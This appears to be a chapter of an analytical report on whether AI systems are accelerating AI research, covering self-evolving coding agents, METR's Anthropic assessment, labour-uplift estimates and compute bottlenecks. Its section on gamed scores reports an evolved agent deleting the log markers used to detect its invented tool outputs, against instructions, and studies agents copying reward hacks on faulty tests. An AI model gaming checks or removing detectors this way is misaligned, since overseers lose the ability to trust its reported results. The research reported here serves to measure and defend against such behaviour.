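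Testing agents on new tasks can reveal larger exaggerations in their measured gains. Liu and colleagues took agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger codebases. The Huxley system's agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but it scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, below the 16.7% of the agent it started from. The Mendel system's agent rose to 26.7%. Its gains therefore seem more general, although the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

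### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

Most of these systems assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at rewriting its own code, which is reasonable because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by correlating the number each system uses to choose parents with the best score any of the parent's descendants later achieved. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

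| Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score (Darwin) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled family record (Huxley) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score accounted for only about 8 to 20% of the variation in its descendants' success (the square of the correlation between the two). Someone watching the scores during such a run would therefore have a poor idea of which lineage was about to improve rapidly.

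The family record seems to predict much better than the agent's own score, but some of the difference arises because these figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weights, the SWE-bench figures are 0.51 for the family record and 0.41 to 0.44 for the agent's own score. The inventors of the Huxley system also ran this comparison themselves, and they measured how good the best descendant became, not how much it improved on its ancestor. An agent that scores 50% and has descendants that score 50% therefore counts as much as one that scores 30% and has descendants that score 50%, although only the second agent's descendants improved on it.

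### Measuring the improver directly

The frozen-improver control in the Darwin experiments, in which the original agent wrote every modification, gives better evidence. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept finding better agents. So the edited agents were apparently better than the original at making modifications. The benefit may be confined to coding, however, where the task and self-improvement require the same skill.

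*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to get round this limit. Each hyperagent is a program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting which AI papers a conference would accept and writing the reward signals that teach a simulated robot to move. Accuracy on the papers rose from 0 to 0.71, and the robotics score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the rewriting part was kept fixed, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21.

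To test the improvers themselves, they then took the rewriting part from these runs, froze it, and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for the unfamiliar job of grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The original improver made no progress in the median run, while the evolved improvers produced graders with a median accuracy of 0.63. Almost all the benefit came from the rewriting part. Transferring it alone gave a median accuracy of 0.62, and transferring only the part that did the earlier tasks gave 0.10. During the first runs, the improvers had written a performance tracker and a memory of what had worked. One entry in the memory recorded that the last change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and included a plan to correct this.

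This is the clearest experimental evidence that an AI system can become better at improving AI systems by editing itself. The size of the effect is less clear, because the initial grader scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and an improver that noticed this could make a large gain quickly.

A longer experiment tested whether improvement compounds, with better improvers producing still better improvers at an increasing rate. The researchers let the evolved and original hyperagents continue to improve themselves on the grading task for 200 rounds. The median scores were 0.64 for the evolved hyperagents and 0.61 for the original ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Compounding should have increased the evolved hyperagents' head start, but the original ones caught up. A limit on the achievable score may have hidden some later growth, since a grader built by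 people scored only 0.67 on the same test. But the experiment gives no positive evidence of acceleration, and Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### Why gains level off, and why short runs hide it

Simpler loops often stop improving within a few rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review experiments in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning, and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. If researchers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models wrote, the models' output also tends to lose variety and quality, an effect called model collapse. The coding systems avoid these failures by using tests to check whether a change worked, but they depend on people to supply the tests.

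Self-improving systems can also break down for mundane reasons. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SICA used less than half its allowance on SWE-bench before it got stuck producing inputs too long for its language model to process.

Even when a loop keeps going, a fixed base model and a fixed set of tasks limit how far it can get. The Mendel system's 93% on Polyglot leaves only 7 points to gain, so its progress there must slow regardless of how its ability to improve itself changes. The accompanying mathematical model also has a ceiling, because an agent starts with a finite number of faults, the editor repairs them with some probability, and improvement ends when none are left. Better evidence helps the editor find faults but does not make it a more skilled editor. In this respect, people improved the system's method of improving itself by designing the new comparisons.

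*HELIX* (2026) is part of newer work that updates the base model and its supporting software together. Updating the base model would remove the most important fixed part of these loops, and with it Ord's main reason for expecting them to run out of gains quickly. It would also make each round slower and more expensive, because the system would have to train a model as well as edit code.

Even without a ceiling, it is hard to tell from a short run whether a loop's improvement is speeding up or slowing down. Consider two systems that each gain 30 points over 20 rounds. Each gain is 2% larger than the last in the first system and 2% smaller in the second. After 10 rounds, the first has gained 13.5 points and the second 16.5. On a 60-task test, that difference is less than two tasks, which is well within the noise.

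A more informative experiment would save the improver at several stages, say after 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, and give every version the same starting agent and budget. If each version produced a larger gain than the one before, and by a growing margin, the system would be compounding over that range. The *Hyperagents* experiment compared only two versions, the original and an evolved one, which can show a difference but not a trend.

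The tasks also make improvement unusually easy. An agent can learn within hours whether a coding change worked, and it loses little if the change failed. When each test needs a large training run, a researcher has to be selective about what to try.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on its own. They call it experimental taste, meaning the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their eight tasks resemble parts of AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model more resistant to hostile prompts. The AI system under test acts as the researcher and may only describe experiments and study the results. A separate coding agent carries out the experiments and is the same in every run. Each run has up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip and 120 hours in total.

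For comparison, 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the tasks under the same limits, with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure, the AI system's multiplier, is the computing time the standard attempt took to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the AI system took. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the AI system reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

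The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out of every score hardly changed the result. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

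A second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how quickly a system reached it, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no significant change of pace. The two measures can diverge because progress within a run usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on a slight gain, a system that matches the expert's result in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, even if it then stops improving. AI systems have become much faster at reaching what a good expert achieves in a week, but the evidence that the quality of their final results is improving at an accelerating rate is weak.

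The models did not have strikingly original ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final submissions by where their methods came from, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs also found none. However, the experts' submissions had no such component either, so the tasks may not reward invention. The models were also weak at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

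The clear scoring rule also helped. On four tasks, the researchers withheld it and told the AI system only that a hidden score existed. The multipliers of two models fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 and from 0.14 to 0.06, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had the scoring rule when they did the tasks.

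These results affect estimates of how strong the self-improvement loop is, because an AI system that needs fewer experiments effectively has more compute to experiment with. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each point of AI capability raises research effort by about 9%, short of the 15% needed to sustain the loop, but that estimate leaves out experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn find that each point also raises the effective amount of experiment compute by about 15%. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself under most of the model's plausible settings. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself under far fewer settings, and under none if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

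Jaffe and Sherburn call such calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that taste improves at the same rate in large projects as in tasks that fit on one chip. *TasteVal* also does not measure how well models choose which problems are worth solving. Companies trained the models it tests, with some help from earlier AI systems; the models did not improve themselves. The trend therefore shows that newer models are potentially better at improving AI, but not how much earlier AI systems contributed to that progress.

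### False improvement through a gamed score

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that exploit flaws in the scoring. In a small example from the Darwin experiments, the base model sometimes invented the output of a tool it hadn't used. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that didn't do this, and detected invented outputs using markers that the agents' software wrote into its logs. One agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications. It still invented outputs, but it had removed the markers used to detect them, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

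Selection can spread cheating even when cheating is rare. If each new agent has a 1% chance of finding a trick that gives it a perfect score, there is a 55% chance that at least one agent in a run of 80 will find it. A system that favours high scores will then build later agents from that one. The run will look like a breakthrough to an outside observer, and a forecaster who used the scores to estimate loop gain would greatly overestimate it.

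Cheating can also spread between agents without any change to the agents themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. They could report the fault, submit honest code that failed the test, or break their instructions by writing code that produced the answer the test expected.

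In one model that Vaid studied closely, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When a label showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. Agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was permitted and how to do it, and rejecting the cheat removed only the permission.

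Self-improving systems have similar shared records. A hyperagent can read the code and scores of all its predecessors, and the Mendel system shows an agent how another one handled the same task. These systems therefore have the conditions for cheating to spread in the same way, but nobody has yet shown that it does, because Vaid's agents did not rewrite themselves. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen a cheat accepted, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, hardly more than the 32% for agents with no such history. A self-modifying agent also passes on its code, and a trick written into the code would reach every descendant, which could make cheating last longer.

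Agents don't always cheat after seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

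Another defence is to hide the deciding test from the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. This would catch an agent that had only learned to pass the visible tests. But every decision to keep or reject a change reveals a little about the hidden test, so a loop that ran for thousands of rounds would keep needing new hidden tests.

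## Measurements inside AI companies

Researchers who build self-improving agents can hold one part fixed and rerun the experiment, but this is not possible with an AI company, where a large organisation of people and AI agents develops the next model. Observers have only three measures, which do not agree well: how fast the company's models improve, how much work its agents finish, and how much faster its staff think they are working.

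### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside study was METR's review of Anthropic in 2026. For eleven weeks from 12 August, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

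The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. The figure for Anthropic alone is higher either because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

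METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers reported "signs of life" there. The assessment therefore describes people working faster with AI at a company that is still far from automating all of their work.

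Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

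METR's assessment had smaller difficulties too. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but it accepts free use of their models. Outsiders therefore have to trust a small team's judgement about evidence they can't see, though none of this suggests that the calculations are wrong.

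The change would have been hard to notice from public data alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see an unchanged trend apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In April, Anthropic described AI's contribution as "well short of" a doubling. By late September its estimate was at least 1.5, while at least one well-informed forecaster had expected no more than 1.3 for the year.

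Even evaluators with access to a company's private data can be slow to determine whether its models have crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But nearly four months after that date, evaluators who had seen the private data could still say only that it was "plausible" the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

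### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used it to estimate labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective speed of human researchers. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this factor must be far above 2 if overall progress has doubled.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute kept growing at its old pace, so software had to supply all the extra progress. If software supplied a share *s* of past growth, it must now advance (1 + *s*)/*s* times as fast. That is 3 times for a share of a half and 2.5 times for a share of two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
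2. Software progress needs labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that progress rises with the square root of each, and that experiment compute has not accelerated. Labour then has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the old pace needed research effort to grow 2.4-fold a year, twice that pace needs it to grow 5.8-fold (2.4 × 2.4). Hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts it at about 10.

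An uplift of 10 means more than having ten times as many researchers, because extra researchers get in one another's way. Cotra compares this uplift to living through ten working days while one day passes outside. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match.

The first step also assumes that when the index rises twice as many points a year, the product of training compute and software efficiency is growing twice as fast. If Anthropic's models had improved faster at tests than at everything else, the software would have advanced less than the scores suggest, and less labour would explain that advance.

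The squaring in the second step also magnifies any error in the first. If software supplied half of past growth, an acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of 7.8, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 requires an uplift of only 3.2. Cotra says that an uplift substantially above or below 10 is plausible, and the arithmetic supports this.

### How much of the acceleration came from compute

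Karthik Tadepalli's reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), concerns the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. A company whose researchers suddenly produce several times as many ideas has a strong reason to buy or free up chips to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

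Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the company also multiplies its experiment compute by *K*. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this speedup and compute 45%. If METR's 80% is the joint effect of labour and compute, AI's direct share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and compute's is 36%.

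The choice makes a great difference to Cotra's estimate. Here are the uplifts that different accelerations would require, using Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, supposing that software supplied half of past growth, and leaving out rising difficulty:

| Acceleration of overall progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour uplift if experiment compute rises in step |
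|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |

There is little public evidence of how far Anthropic raised its experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats a remark by one of the researchers METR interviewed that staff are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". This fits Tadepalli's account, but researchers could equally well be short of compute because their company has failed to provide enough.

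The weakest assumption is that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much a company buys. Chips are scarce, and a company that moves them from serving customers to research gives up revenue. If the price of extra compute rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share returns to 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. The share could also return to 80% if Anthropic adjusted slowly, but it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe.

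The dispute matters because a software intelligence explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose labour and experiment compute both doubled, and software progress doubled with them. Without the extra compute, the same AI systems would speed up progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5 times. To double the pace, they would have to raise labour 3.5-fold. So the more of last year's acceleration came from compute, the less of it would continue if the company could not keep adding chips, and the weaker the self-improvement loop is without them.

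METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may both be right, because they estimate different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have had fewer ideas to test and less reason to pay for testing them, so the extra compute is partly an effect of AI. Any estimate of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI should account for that compute, as should any estimate of a loop that includes the economy, where revenue from better AI pays for more chips, but an estimate of the software loop has to exclude it.

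### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would have taken a person two to four hours. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users.

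With differences that large, the average depends on which tasks people give the agents. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would complete 52%. If three-quarters were monitoring, they would complete about 66% without having improved. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well and presumably hand over more of them, which would raise the average, but they also become more ambitious, which would lower it. The rise from 23% to 46% is large enough to take seriously, but changes in the mix of tasks make it an imprecise measure of how much the agents improved.

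It may also understate how much the agents' usefulness changed. Consider a project made of four such tasks in a row, where no one steps in to fix a failure. If the tasks succeed independently, the chance of finishing the project was 0.23⁴, or 0.3%, in March, and 0.46⁴, or 4.5%, in October. Doubling the success rate on single tasks therefore raises the chance of finishing the project sixteenfold. But the project would still usually fail, so someone who tracked only whole projects would have seen little change over those seven months. That person would be surprised by the results at 79% per task, where the chance of finishing is 39%.

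The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, comparable to what a company might pay the researcher. OpenAI spends less than this, because running its own models costs it less than list price. Still, the figure suggests that AI labour's share of research spending is no longer minor, and the strength of the self-improvement loop depends heavily on that share.

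OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as code written and experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

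### Longer tasks and harder tests

Outside the companies, the best-known measure is still METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can complete half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, it would pass 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, within a year.

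Growth with a constant doubling time is fast, but the trend accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. METR's earlier estimate, for the period since 2023, was 131 days, and the new one is about 110 days. That makes the trend about 1.2 times as steep, well short of the factor of 1.9 that METR found inside Anthropic. The two results cover different periods and models, and a point on the capability index need not correspond to any fixed number of doublings. Still, someone relying on time horizons alone would have concluded that the pace had changed only modestly.

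The tests are getting harder to make. When METR tested Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, it could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. METR needs human completion times for comparison, and a 27-hour task occupies a skilled person for most of a week. Many of the new tasks therefore rely on estimates of how long a person would take. Estimates that are twice the true times would double the measured horizon and put the forecast off by 3.6 months.

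The tests that are easiest to score also overstate models' abilities, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success. To test judgement as well, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

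Models performed better in Anthropic's results. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments at which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. Anthropic gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the outcome of the session, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It favored the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher went wrong, and a model from the same family did the judging, the rise between models is more informative than either percentage.

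Speed-ups are much larger on clearly scored work. Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and less than a year later Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. If AI research consisted only of such tasks, it would already have sped up far more than twofold, so the rest of the work must be holding it back. The size of that effect depends on judgement, which nobody has found a good way to test.

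### Why staff estimates mislead

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to measure it. The standard example is METR's trial in early 2025, which randomly assigned the programming jobs that a group of open-source developers could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The AI systems they used are long out of date, so the result is not evidence of how useful AI is now, but it does show that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong while doing work they know well.

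Part of the error comes from the developers' inexperience with AI, which researchers at AI companies don't share. Another part comes from counting time saved on tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI, and this problem has probably become more serious. Suppose an engineer uses an AI agent to chart a project's dependencies in an hour, and doing it by hand would have taken twenty. The engineer will remember a twentyfold speed-up. But the engineer would never have made the chart without AI, and if it is worth only an hour of ordinary work, there is no real gain.

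Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that output was about four times what it would be without AI, though Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long respondents spent on it. METR (2026) criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for similar reasons, including its small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

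METR can't easily repeat its trial, because developers now dislike working without AI too much to agree to it. Its recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is better evidence than a poll, but it compares one model with another and doesn't measure the total uplift over working without AI.

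Records of what people produce offer another check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model puts the uplift at the square root of 8, or 2.8, according to Thomas Kwa of METR. This is his personal view, and some colleagues dispute it. Kwa (2026) shows that the estimate depends little on how easily code and other work substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes wordier code. In METR's old trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code for a job when they could use AI, and correcting for a difference of that size lowers the uplift to around 2.

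| Basis | Period | Labour uplift at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff poll | March 2026 | 4 |
| Amount of code, Kwa | April to June 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Informal staff reports, quoted by Cotra | Autumn 2026 | about 12 |
| Pace of progress, Cotra | Autumn 2026 | about 10 |
| Pace of progress, if experiment compute rose in step | Autumn 2026 | 2 to 3, before rising difficulty |

Some of this spread reflects real improvement in the models between spring and autumn, but much of it does not. The agreement between 10 and 12 is less reassuring than it looks, because staff estimates have tended to run high. A forecaster who starts from 2.5 will expect very different years ahead from one who starts from 12, even if they agree about everything else in the model.

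### What one year can show

There is fairly good evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration will reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains that this would require three steps. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to raise total research effort even if compute does not keep up, and the effort has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the assessment shows that the supply of labour responds to better AI much more strongly than expected.

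The evidence on total effort is more mixed. Progress about doubled without a shortage of compute, which counts against the view that a bottleneck would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a shortage could still slow progress later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the objection. And if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, the past year was a weak test of the objection.

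Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which for a while made it easier to turn effort into better AI. A gain like that could run out. Overall, Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it still "could go either way."

A year of doubled progress is consistent with very different futures. Here are three, with progress measured in years at the old pace:

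| | One-off boost | Lasting boost | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at the start of the first year | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pace at the end of the first year | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Progress in the first year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress in the second year | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In the last column, the pace grows by the same percentage every month. After six months, this column shows 0.7 years of progress and the other two show 1.0 each. That gap of 0.3 is much too small to detect with an index whose estimate for a whole year ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. By the end of the second year, the totals are 3, 4 and 9 years, and even a rough index could distinguish 9 from the others, provided the tests were still hard enough to measure further progress.

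## Chips, power and experiments as limits

A software intelligence explosion would run on chips that companies already have, so its strength depends on how much progress AI systems working as researchers can make without more chips. Companies need chips to run these systems, test their ideas and train the next model, as well as to serve paying customers.

A more efficient model lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but if each test of their ideas takes as much compute as before, many of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. Tests took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

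A shortage of compute for training could also stop progress. The same paper gives an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving the algorithms further has no effect unless training compute also grows. The paper adds that researchers may have found methods that depend on scale because their compute kept growing, in which case they might look for other methods if that growth stopped.

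### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, so enough of one can make up for a fixed amount of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input eventually limits output.

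Suppose labour *L* and experiment compute *C* have equal weight in a company's research output, and both start at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output is the square root of *L* × *C*, so ten times the labour on the same chips gives √10, or about 3.2, times the output. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*). Ten times the labour then gives 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8, times the output, and output can never double without more compute, however much labour is added.

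| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The row for 0.83 matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. Compute is a bottleneck in that case, but a year of progress at the old pace would still take only 12 days, which most people would call an explosion. The early stages also look similar whether or not there is a ceiling. With ten times the labour, output is 2.8 at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 at an elasticity of 1, so a company might not discover its ceiling until it got much closer to it.

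The elasticity also affects the research returns, *r*, needed for progress to accelerate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate this threshold for a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* has to exceed 1, as in the simpler models. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, only half of research effort grows with AI labour, so *r* has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, research effort can't grow past a fixed limit, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

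### One data set and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to chip rental costs. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

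Researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow, so the second version of the analysis measures compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the newest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

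The same facts can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company triples its compute per researcher. The elasticity is then log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. Now suppose the newest model also takes three times as much compute as the last one. A test at the newest model's size costs 1.5 times what a test at the last model's size did, but the company can run exactly as many per researcher as before, so the elasticity is 0.

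Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the newest models to the analysis should not have changed the result. The first result is also fragile, dropping to 1.5 with only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error.

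The second result held up in every check, but it depends on a weak assumption. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant by assumption, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments took about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, rather than a third as much, though some of that gap may come from different definitions. The result would be distorted if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, but not if the error was the same size every year.

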